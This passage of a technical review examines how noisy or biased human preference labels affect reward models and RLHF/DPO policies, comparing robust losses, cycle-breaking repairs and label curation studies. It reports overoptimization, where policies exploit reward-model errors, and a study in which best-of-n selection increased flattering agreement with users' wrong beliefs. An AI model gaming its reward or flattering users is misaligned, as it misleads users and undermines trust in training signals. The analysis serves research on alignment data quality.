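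More labels and larger reward models gave better policies and less overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 labels, the reward models learned almost nothing. A penalty for drifting from the starting model had the same effect as stopping early. Overoptimization occurred even though this experiment had no wrong labels, because a reward model trained on limited data makes mistakes of its own. Perfect labelling therefore wouldn't prevent overoptimization.

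In 2023 Thomas Coste and colleagues added flipped labels to this kind of experiment and scored each answer with several reward models at once, so that an answer gains less when only one model overrates it. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded the same year that such ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models but don't eliminate it.

DPO has the same problem, even though it omits the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall with DPO-style training, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted those results.

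The newest work links the safe amount of training to the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove in a simplified model that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of labels and K is the divergence from the starting policy. Once K passes log M, further training can't bring a real gain, however much the score rises.

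They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, answers from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. As they increased the number of labels, M, from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold score closely followed √log M. The pattern persisted when they drew labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model, which made 33.6% of the labels contradict the gold model's preference. The fit was a little less close, which they attribute to needing more labels before the errors average out. They used best-of-n and an idealised form of policy training, and leave tests with human labels and full training to future work.

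The formula also implies that returns diminish quickly. Increasing the labels tenfold, from 30,000 to 300,000, raises √log M by only about 11%.

### Why more labels don't cure a habit

In the pairs from the earlier example, 55% of careful raters prefer the shorter answer. If a random 20% of labels flip, the shorter answer still gets 53% of the labels. If 20% of raters instead choose the longer answer out of habit, the shorter one gets 44%. The table gives the chance that most labels on such pairs will wrongly favour the longer answer.

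| Number of labels | Wrong result with random flips | Wrong result with a length habit |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 27% | 89% |
| 1,001 | 3% | over 99.9% |
| 10,001 | under 0.1% | practically certain |

With random flips, a larger dataset corrects the mistake. With the habit, it makes the reward model more certain of the wrong answer.

A consistent labeling error teaches a reward model a wrong preference only if the error follows a visible feature of the answers, such as length or flattery. *Beyond Binary Preferences* tested a consistent shift in how raters use a grading scale, and benchmark scores barely changed. If all raters are a little too generous, the reward model doesn't learn from this to prefer long or flattering answers.

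Random flips can also increase length bias. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped, although the swaps ignored length. Length is easy to detect, so a model may rely on it more when the labels give weaker evidence about subtler qualities. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* similarly found that smaller models relied more on length. In that paper, adding a length correction to the training loss didn't stop overoptimization and may have made it worse.

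Shapira and colleagues directly tested whether the direction of the bias matters for flattery. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored the replies with public reward models. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average.

A reward model then selected the best of a growing number of ordinary answers. Selecting from more answers increased flattery on questions where the model favoured agreement and reduced it on the others. Purely random error would not have shifted the answers in either direction.

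This shows how a biased reward affects answers, but not that raters caused the bias, because Shapira and colleagues didn't examine the labels used to train those reward models. They conjecture that the bias will be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may share the misconception. They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing flattery. A developer who uses this penalty needs a program that reliably detects agreement, and a policy could learn to exploit that program's mistakes too.

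None of these studies ran the cleaner comparison, which would be to train one policy on a dataset with 20% of its labels reversed at random and another on the same dataset with 20% reversed in favour of the longer answer.

### Losses that tolerate wrong labels

Developers can also change the training loss to make wrong labels less harmful. Label smoothing treats every label as slightly doubtful:

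L = −(1 − α) log p − α log(1 − p)

Here p is the probability that the reward model gives to the recorded choice, and α is the amount of doubt. Smoothing discourages the model from confidently memorising individual labels. It doesn't correct flipped labels, and it has the same effect on the average gap as flipping more labels.

The corrected loss analysed by Chowdhury and colleagues restores the original gap if the developer knows the flip rate. The next table gives the results of both losses on the pairs from the last example, where the correct gap is 0.20 in favour of the shorter answer.

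| Training loss | Gap with 20% random flips | Gap when 20% choose the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.12 | −0.24 |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.2 | 0.07 | −0.14 |
| Correction for a 20% flip rate | 0.20 | −0.41 |

The correction works perfectly for random label flips but makes length bias worse. It assumes that the majority preference is right but its margin is too small, so it enlarges every majority, including those caused by length bias.

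The correction also applies one flip rate to every pair. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates a separate rate for each pair from the lengths of the answers, how predictable the text is to the language model, and how far apart the model scores the two answers. Training then gives less weight to labels that look doubtful. At an estimated flip rate of 20%, a label to which the model assigns a 90% probability keeps 73% of its usual weight, and one with a 10% probability keeps 23%. If the estimated rate exceeds 50%, training reverses the label.

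Their estimate stays the same when the two answers trade places. This fits a rater who gets tired and careless when the answers are long, but not one who always picks the longer answer, because that rater is wrong only when the shorter one is better.

In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) looked for wrong labels in HH-RLHF. They trained ten reward models on the dataset and averaged the models' score gaps between the chosen and rejected answers in each pair. In about a quarter of the training pairs, the rejected answer scored higher on average. In one of these pairs, a user asks how to study efficiently, and the rater preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of sensible advice.

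When GPT-4 judged a separate set of pairs, it agreed with the recorded label 96% of the time in the group with the highest gaps and 16% of the time in the group with the lowest. A reward model trained only on the fifth of the training pairs with the lowest gaps did worse than chance. Reversing or softening those labels improved the model.

However, the ten models all learned from the same labels. If most raters in a dataset favour long answers, all ten models may too. They will then give a negative gap to a comparison in which the rater rightly chose the short answer, and the method will reverse one of the few correct labels.

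Wu reports a result that is hard to reconcile with this. Reversing the 30% of labels with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. One would expect the opposite, because a reversed label contradicts the rest of the data most when the preference is clear. If "smallest" includes negative gaps, Wu's result also contradicts Wang and colleagues, who improved a reward model by reversing labels with negative gaps in the same dataset. Someone should repeat Wu's experiment before developers rely on it.

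Filtering out doubtful pairs has similar limits. Gao, Alon and Metzler kept only pairs with a clear gap in score. This removed over half the data but improved the policy when errors fell mainly on close pairs. Filtering didn't help when labels were flipped uniformly, because those errors are just as common among clear pairs. They also measured the gaps with the gold model, which a developer with human labels doesn't have. A heavier penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't help either.

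The measured gains from robust losses are often small. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) compares how often several versions of DPO predict the preferred answer:

| Method | No added flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| DPO with label smoothing | 63.5% | 55.3% |
| Dr. DPO, the paper's own method | 66.2% | 58.8% |

Smoothing made almost no difference. Dr. DPO led by 3.6 points with 40% of labels flipped, but it already led by 2.6 points without any added flips. Part of that 2.6-point lead may come from handling errors already in the data.

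### Is careful labelling still worth the money?

The best argument against paying for careful labels is their price. By the bound of Chowdhury and colleagues, cutting the flip rate from 20% to 10% is worth as much as buying 1.8 times as many labels. If careful labels cost three times as much, the developer should buy more of the cheap ones. Even that may not help much, since in the formula of Aouad and colleagues, going from 300,000 labels to 1.8 times as many raises the achievable gain by about 2%. This combination of results is rough because they describe different methods, but it fits the experiments in which policies improved despite very high flip rates.

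This reasoning applies only to random errors, because neither extra labels nor the correction removes errors that consistently lean one way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that, in other kinds of machine learning, larger datasets haven't reliably stopped models from amplifying bias. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* also warns that policy training amplifies a reward model's errors.

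Even when label errors are random, a developer can't assume that the flip rate is low. In a separate experiment by Wu, 50 people judged pairs from HH-RLHF and agreed with the recorded labels only 56% of the time. If random errors caused all the disagreement and were equally common in the new judgments and the recorded labels, each set would be wrong on 33% of pairs. Some of the disagreement must come from differences in taste, so the true error rate is probably lower, but 33% is not far below the level at which Gao, Alon and Metzler saw quality collapse.

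The same experiment suggests that developers can't tell whether raters chose carefully by asking for their reasons. On four of the 20 pairs, Wu showed each person the answer they had rejected and told them they had chosen it. In 91% of these cases, they wrote a justification without objecting. Because the switch came after the choice, this doesn't prove that the original choice was careless. But it suggests that raters could also write plausible reasons for careless choices.

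Some labelling faults have causes other than the raters, and no loss function would have corrected them. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset scored by GPT-4. Fixing the bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. People found it only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release.

Liu and colleagues argue that a developer can do little about bad labels after collecting them, and should therefore monitor raters while they work. This goes too far for random errors, because a corrected loss can offset much of their effect if there are enough labels. But the correction needs a flip rate, and repeating questions is one of the few ways to estimate it. A developer with a limited budget could accept random errors and spend the money for careful labelling on pairs in which the longer or more flattering answer is clearly worse, because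 extra cheap labels on those pairs would only repeat the raters' bias toward length and flattery.

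## Whether cleaned labels give better reward models

A developer can try to clean the labels before training instead of choosing a loss that tolerates wrong ones. Several projects report better models after doing so, but most of them removed contradictions, dropped the hardest pairs and brought in new judges at the same time, so any of these changes could explain the gain.

### Two ways to break a cycle

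Suppose a developer has labels for all ten pairs of five answers, A to E. A beats the other four, and E loses to the other four. Among the remaining three, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats B.

*Cheems* would treat B, C and D as a tie. Its algorithm draws an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison, or one arrow each way if the rater called a tie. It then finds loops, merges the answers in each loop into a single point, and repeats until no loops remain. Here, A ranks above the tie and E below it. Seven of the ten pairs still have a winner, and the other three are dropped from the training data.

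The other repair removes as few preferences as possible. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses it in a method called Topological Consensus Rewards. Here, dropping "D over B" is enough, and the nine remaining preferences give the order A, B, C, D, E. Finding the smallest set of removals is slow for large groups, so the method uses a shortcut. It puts any answer that beats all the rest at the top and any that loses to all the rest at the bottom. When neither exists, it places the answer with the highest number of wins minus losses next. It then drops every preference that contradicts the resulting order.

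An answer's reward is its wins minus its losses among the remaining preferences, so A to E get rewards of 4, 1, 0, −1 and −4. Before the repair, B, C and D each had two wins and two losses, so their rewards were equal. The new gap between B and D comes entirely from which preference the algorithm dropped, and that choice was arbitrary.

The two repairs rest on different assumptions about what causes cycles. *Cheems* merges the answers in a cycle, assuming that they are of similar quality. Merging also suits a genuine cycle, in which no answer is best overall. *Topological Consensus Rewards* assumes that there is a true order and that random labeling errors create the cycles. Even if that is right, a single circular triad gives little guidance about which label is wrong. If a rater reverses 20% of labels at random, a label dropped from a circular triad is wrong only 40% of the time.

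Removing a wrong label works much better than merging answers when the label reverses two answers that are far apart in the true order. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, D, E and the rater's only mistake is to choose E over A. Removing that one label restores the order and keeps nine correct labels. *Cheems* would merge all five answers, because each belongs to a loop, and leave no training pairs for the prompt.

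Large groups contain more slips of this kind. Liu, Zhang and colleagues simulated groups of 8 to 12 answers in which between 10% and 30% of preferences were wrong. Of the preferences the algorithm dropped, 85% were errors, compared with 76% in groups of 8. Neither repair affects a labeler's habit of choosing the longer answer.

### When only the repair changes

Liu, Zhang and colleagues also ran the cleanest experiment on removing cycles, although the labels came from an AI judge, Qwen3-32B, which compared candidate answers to 1,000 prompts from real users. The researchers turned its preferences into rewards in several ways and trained the policy, Qwen3-14B, five times with each. The table gives the average score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, as judged by GPT-4.1.

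| Treatment of the preferences | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| No repair (each answer's win rate) | 51.6 |
| Random removal | 51.6 |
| Reversing preferences instead of removing them | 51.0 |
| HodgeRank (the scores that fit all the preferences best) | 52.5 |
| Topological Consensus Rewards | 52.9 |

The judge and prompts are the same in every row, so the data didn't become easier or come from a different source. But the gain of 1.3 points is small. Scores varied by about one point between runs, and a gap this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

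Results on other tests are mixed. On the first turn of MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, the repair raised the policy's score from 7.58 to 8.06, more than chance would explain. A second policy, Qwen3-8B, rose from 6.89 to 7.46. On WritingBench, the first policy improved slightly and the second didn't improve. The repair probably helps with some tasks.

If the random control, RandomResolve, removed preferences until no cycles remained, as its name implies, then its preferences were as free of contradictions as the full method's. Yet its policy did no better than one trained without repair. This would mean that removing contradictions is not enough, and that the benefit depends on removing incorrect labels. Reversing the suspected labels did slightly worse still, which would make sense if many of them were correct.

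The same paper shows that a judge with fewer cycles can be less accurate. Its cycle incidence rate is the share of prompts whose candidate answers contain at least one cycle. With four answers per prompt, the rate was 5.0% for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Four answers form four triads, so the share of circular triads is lower, at roughly 1% to 4%. When the researchers gave Qwen3-32B different instructions, the version with the fewest cycles was also the least accurate. It had cycles on 2.3% of prompts and chose the right answer 76.8% of the time, while another version had cycles on 6.7% of prompts and was right 85.7% of the time. The version with the fewest cycles also called more ties, and under the paper's definition a tie can't be part of a cycle.

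This method turns preferences directly into rewards for the policy and trains no reward model. Its theory assumes that every comparison is equally likely to be mislabeled. Human raters probably make most of their mistakes on close pairs, where mistakes create few cycles and so leave little evidence for correcting the labels.

An earlier experiment, in *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024), took human comparisons of summaries and deliberately flipped 10% of the labels. The paper's method, REPAIR, ranks the summaries by wins minus losses, divided by the number of comparisons. It then generates a new label for every pair whose order the ranking settles. This removed all cycles but also raised the number of labels from 14,800 to 30,900.

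The researchers trained the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct to compare summaries, once on the flipped labels and once on the repaired ones. Training on the repaired labels made its judgments more consistent, raising the share of five-summary sets judged without a cycle from 91.9% to 95.4%. Its agreement with people barely changed, going from 70.3% to 70.1%, even though the repaired set had twice as much data.

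That improvement wouldn't help a reward model, because its scores can't form a cycle even without cleaning. Cleaning can help only by making the scores more accurate. REPAIR probably couldn't improve accuracy much here, since reversing 10% of labels barely lowered it in Wu's experiment.

### Human labels as a filter

*Cheems* trained reward models on cleaned human labels. Each prompt has five overlapping groups of three answers, which give 15 comparisons. Five pairs of answers appear in two groups each, and different raters judge the two groups. The other five pairs appear in only one group.

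Many of the cycles are therefore disagreements between people. If one rater prefers A to B and another prefers B to A, their preferences form a cycle and the algorithm records a tie. The published test set has 2,492 prompts and 17,600 pairs with a winner, or about seven of the ten possible pairs per prompt. The other three are ties that either the raters or the algorithm declared. Pairs on which people disagree are probably the hardest, so this procedure makes the data smaller and easier.

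For training, *Cheems* combines two sets of labels. Human raters labelled answers to 3,260 prompts, producing about 38,000 pairs. GPT-4o compared every pair of answers to another set of 27,861 prompts, producing about 332,000 pairs. A reward model trained on the human labels then filtered GPT-4o's labels and resolved their contradictions. To reduce length bias, the developers also balanced the number of pairs in which the longer answer won and lost.

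The next table compares reward models built on the same language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The *Cheems* score averages the share of pairs a model orders correctly and the share of prompts on which it orders every pair correctly, over two kinds of prompt. RewardBench is a separate English test.

| Training labels | *Cheems* test | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.549 | 0.822 |
| GPT-4o, balanced by length | 0.571 | 0.865 |
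| GPT-4o, filtered by the human-trained model | 0.632 | 0.909 |
| GPT-4o, filtered and balanced | 0.634 | 0.917 |
| Human | 0.647 | 0.897 |
| Human, plus GPT-4o filtered and balanced | 0.657 | 0.919 |

The final model orders 85.7% of pairs correctly on prompts from public datasets and 83.2% on prompts from real users, compared with about 75% on both for the best earlier reward model. The final model orders every pair correctly on 50.8% of the public-dataset prompts and 43.1% of the real-user prompts, compared with 32.9% and 31.1% for the earlier model.

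Part of this lead may come from how *Cheems* made the test. The raters' training labels and the test labels follow the same guidelines and the same rule for merging cycles. If the raters share a habit, such as preferring moderately longer answers, a reward model can learn it from the training labels and score higher on the test as a result. On RewardBench, whose labels come from elsewhere, training on the human labels gives slightly worse results than training on the filtered GPT-4o labels. *Cheems* attributes this to the small size of the human set. Its final model also scores below several others on RewardBench, the best of which reaches 0.943.

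Some evidence from outside the *Cheems* test supports it. The researchers took 26 public reward models, used each to pick the best of 32 answers, and had people or GPT-4o judge the picks. Scores on the test predicted these results better than RewardBench scores did, including on English prompts, and better than scores on a version of the test labelled by GPT-4o. The human labels therefore seem to carry information that is useful outside the test.

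The filter's effect is also fairly convincing, since it raised the score on RewardBench by 0.087. But besides removing contradictions, the filter brought the raters' judgement into GPT-4o's labels and probably discarded many close pairs. Length balancing, which has nothing to do with cycles, raised the score on the same test by about half as much. *Cheems* didn't train a model on GPT-4o's labels with only the cycles removed, or on the human labels with the cycles left in. Each result also comes from a single training run, so small differences, such as 0.632 against 0.634, mean little.

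Between 26% and 32% of GPT-4o's labels conflicted with the final order, compared with about a fifth of the raters' labels. These figures aren't a fair comparison of consistency. GPT-4o judged each pair separately, while the raters saw three answers together and so had less opportunity to contradict themselves. However, the raters' labels also include disagreements between raters, which can add conflicts.

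### Correcting labels instead of dropping them

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered a much larger collection of 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and trained reward models on the 26 million that passed their checks.

In the stage that involved people, AI models first noted each pair's task type, whether the choice was objective, how controversial it was and what a good answer needed, and wrote a short guideline for judging the pair. Raters used these notes to label some of the pairs. They could use search engines and AI assistants but had to make the final decision themselves. Fewer than 20 raters produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week over about nine months.

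The project then repeated the same steps eight times:

1. Train a reward model on labels from AI judges and test it on the human labels.
2. Find new pairs that resemble the ones it got wrong or was unsure about.
3. Have several AI judges label the new pairs, after showing them similar pairs that people had already labelled.

The number of new pairs depended on the reward model's confidence. The project retrieved eight similar pairs if the model chose wrongly and two if it gave the right answer a probability of 0.75.

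A second stage used no new human labels. If the current best reward model agreed with a pair's public label, the project could keep the pair unchanged. Otherwise AI judges decided. In another check, a pair passed if its public label matched a separate reward model, trained only on human-verified labels, and also matched either the AI judges or the current best reward model.

To test the method, the researchers relabelled the human-verified pairs in four ways and measured how often the new labels matched the existing ones.

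| Who relabelled the pairs | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI judges alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI judges with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| AI judges with human curation and similar labelled pairs | 93% | 84% |

The standard of comparison favours the combined method, so these results don't show that it is more accurate than people. The existing labels came from people who had AI tools and the same guidance. The AI judges in the last row also saw examples from that set, so they may have learned the project's way of judging. That would help produce uniform labels, but it wouldn't prove that the labels are right. Liu, Zeng and colleagues also cite these figures as evidence that their method reduces contradictory preferences, but they don't report the number of cycles before and after applying it.

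The training experiments are stronger evidence. The researchers ran them on an early version of the collection and averaged the results over several reward-model benchmarks.

| Training data after eight rounds | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public pairs with their original labels | 72.2 |
| Pairs kept by AI judges and a reward model, without human guidance | 74.2 |
| Pairs kept after human and AI curation | 79.0 |
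| The same, plus rejected pairs with their labels reversed | 83.0 |

The most informative comparison is between the top and bottom rows. The last version keeps the rejected pairs but reverses their labels, so it has nearly as many pairs as the uncurated version, and they are mostly the same pairs. The gain of 10.8 points can't come from having more data, and selecting easier pairs can explain only a small part of it, so most of it must come from changing the labels.

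When people checked samples from the second stage, they agreed with 86% of the labels that the method kept and 92% of those that it reversed. If these rates held for all 40 million pairs, with 26 million kept and 14 million reversed, about 41% of the labels were wrong before cleaning and 12% afterwards. This estimate is rough and relies on the project's own standard for a correct label, and the researchers warn that not every rejected pair was mislabelled. But 41% is within the range where Gao, Alon and Metzler saw policies deteriorate quickly.

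Many of these errors probably followed a pattern. Random errors should average out over millions of pairs, even if they are common. Yet when the researchers added 12 million uncurated pairs, the reward model did no better than the initial one. AI models labelled much of the public data, and biases those models share could explain the pattern. By contrast, 290,000 curated pairs were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion.

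Another experiment varied the information and tools that raters had. The same raters labelled three similar sets of pairs, and each set of labels improved a reward model that initially scored 71.0. The score rose to 71.4 when raters saw only the conversation and the two answers, to 72.1 when they also had the AI-written notes and guideline for each pair, and to 74.2 when they could use search engines and AI assistants as well.

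This is rare evidence on how written guidance affects human labels and the reward models trained on them. The guidance added 0.7 points, which may be chance, since the three sets already differed by 0.6 points before the experiment. The tools added another 2.1 points, probably because raters could check facts and run code instead of relying on their impressions.

The data did become easier in other ways. Raters worked on objective and uncontroversial pairs first, and the project discarded any pair they couldn't decide. The researchers suspect this suits the benchmarks, which also consist mostly of pairs with a clear winner. A reward model trained on this data could do well on those benchmarks but still predict people's preferences poorly when they depend on taste.

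Policies trained with the new reward model did improve, though. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 40.9 on four benchmarks of chat and instruction following when trained with the new 8-billion-parameter reward model, compared with 34.4 when trained with an older 27-billion-parameter one from the same company. For Qwen2.5-7B, the scores were 52.3 and 49.0. The two reward models also differ in other ways, including the amount of data, so these gains can't be attributed to the cleaning alone.

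### Do pairs with clear winners make better training data?

If part of the benefit comes from easier pairs, a developer might train only on pairs that everyone agrees about. Gooding and Mansoor (2023) tested this in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using human comparisons of summaries in which several people had judged the same pair. The votes split 11 to 11 on one pair, and all 22 people chose the same summary on another.

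One experiment compared reward models trained on four sets of 2,000 pairs each: the pairs with the highest agreement, the pairs with the lowest, pairs with a spread of agreement levels, and a random sample. The model trained on the spread was the most accurate on 1,267 new pairs, and the model trained on the lowest-agreement pairs was clearly the worst.

The sets were the same size, so the number of pairs can't explain the result. The low-agreement set did poorly because when votes split evenly, neither label is better than the other, so cleaning has nothing to correct. The mixed set did better than the high-agreement set, which suggests that reward models learn too little about small differences from unanimous pairs. But the test pairs were also a random sample, so the mixed set may have done better because it resembled them more closely.

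The best training data also depended on which quality the reward model had to judge. Gooding and Mansoor compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of other summaries. For factual accuracy, the model trained on high-agreement labels had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the experts, and the one trained on a spread of agreement levels had 0.35. For relevance, the second model did better, with 0.74 against 0.51. Almost everyone can agree that a summary is bad if it gets the facts wrong, but choosing what to include requires finer judgement.

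Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*. They call data consistent when the gap in quality is about the same size from one pair to the next, regardless of whether raters repeat their choices or avoid cycles. They train a first reward model on all the data, then drop the pairs with a small gap between the model's two scores. They report that the gain in data quality can outweigh the loss of data.

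Their theoretical argument starts from the fact that most datasets record only one choice per pair. If careful raters prefer A 80% of the time, a single label still records a complete win for A. They calculate the average squared error this causes in the training loss as

[Var(p) + (1 − E(p))²] · E(g²)

where p is the probability of the recorded choice, g is the gap between the two scores, E is an average over pairs and Var is the variance. If every pair has p = 0.8, the term in square brackets is 0.04. If half the pairs have p = 0.6 and half have p = 1, the average is still 0.8 but the term doubles to 0.08. That is the case for gaps of similar size.

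The formula multiplies two averages, which is valid only if p and g vary independently. They don't, because in the paper p is calculated from g. Without multiplying averages, the error for one pair is (1 − p)² · g², which is 0.026 when p is 0.6, 0.077 when p is 0.8 and 0.002 when p is 0.99. Very clear pairs still have the lowest error, but moderately clear pairs have a higher error than close ones. The theory therefore supports keeping only near-certain pairs better than it supports preferring larger gaps in general.

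The filter finds labels that another judge disputes. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs from HH-RLHF twelve times each. GPT-4 agreed with the recorded label 83% of the time on the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps, but less than half the time on the fifth with the smallest gaps. Dropping the small-gap pairs removes both wrong labels and hard questions, so if the reward model improves, we can't tell which removal mattered.

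The two studies also measured success differently. One of their measures, calibrated accuracy, uses the size of the gaps between scores. A reward model trained on clear pairs tends to produce wider gaps, which can raise this figure even if the model doesn't choose the better answer more often. Gooding and Mansoor counted correct choices, and they selected data using people's votes instead of a model's scores. These differences may be enough to explain why one study favours a mixture and the other doesn't.

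### The trial that would settle it

To isolate the effect of removing cycles, a developer needs human labels in which cycles can appear. Each rater could compare five answers in all ten pairings for many prompts. The developer would then train reward models on three versions of the same data:

- the original labels;
- the labels after a repair that removes the fewest preferences needed to break every cycle;
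- the original labels with the same number of preferences removed from each prompt, chosen from pairs that are equally close in quality but without regard to cycles.

If the repaired version beats the original but only matches the third version, the benefit came from easier pairs. If it beats both, removing contradictions helped. A fourth version could merge the answers in each cycle. Merging discards more pairs, so this version would need its own control of the same size.

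People who did not label the training data should judge the test pairs, and they should not use the rule for cycles that produced that data. The test should also include golden questions in which the shorter answer is clearly right, to check whether a bias toward longer answers remains after the repair. Finally, the developer should train a policy with each reward model and have new raters compare the policies' answers.

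The effect may well be small. A rater who reverses 20% of labels gets, on average, two of a prompt's ten comparisons wrong. Breaking all the cycles usually removes only about one label, so about half the errors would remain even if every removed label were wrong. The trial would also need about 15 training runs of each version to have a 90% chance of detecting a 1.3-point gain, if policy scores varied as much as in the experiment on Topological Consensus Rewards.

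None of these studies ran this trial. The experiment on Topological Consensus Rewards has nearly the right controls but uses an AI judge. REPAIR uses human labels but doubles their number, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* changes labels without tracking cycles. The cheapest first step would be for the *Cheems* team to train a reward model on its unmerged human labels, since it has already paid for them.
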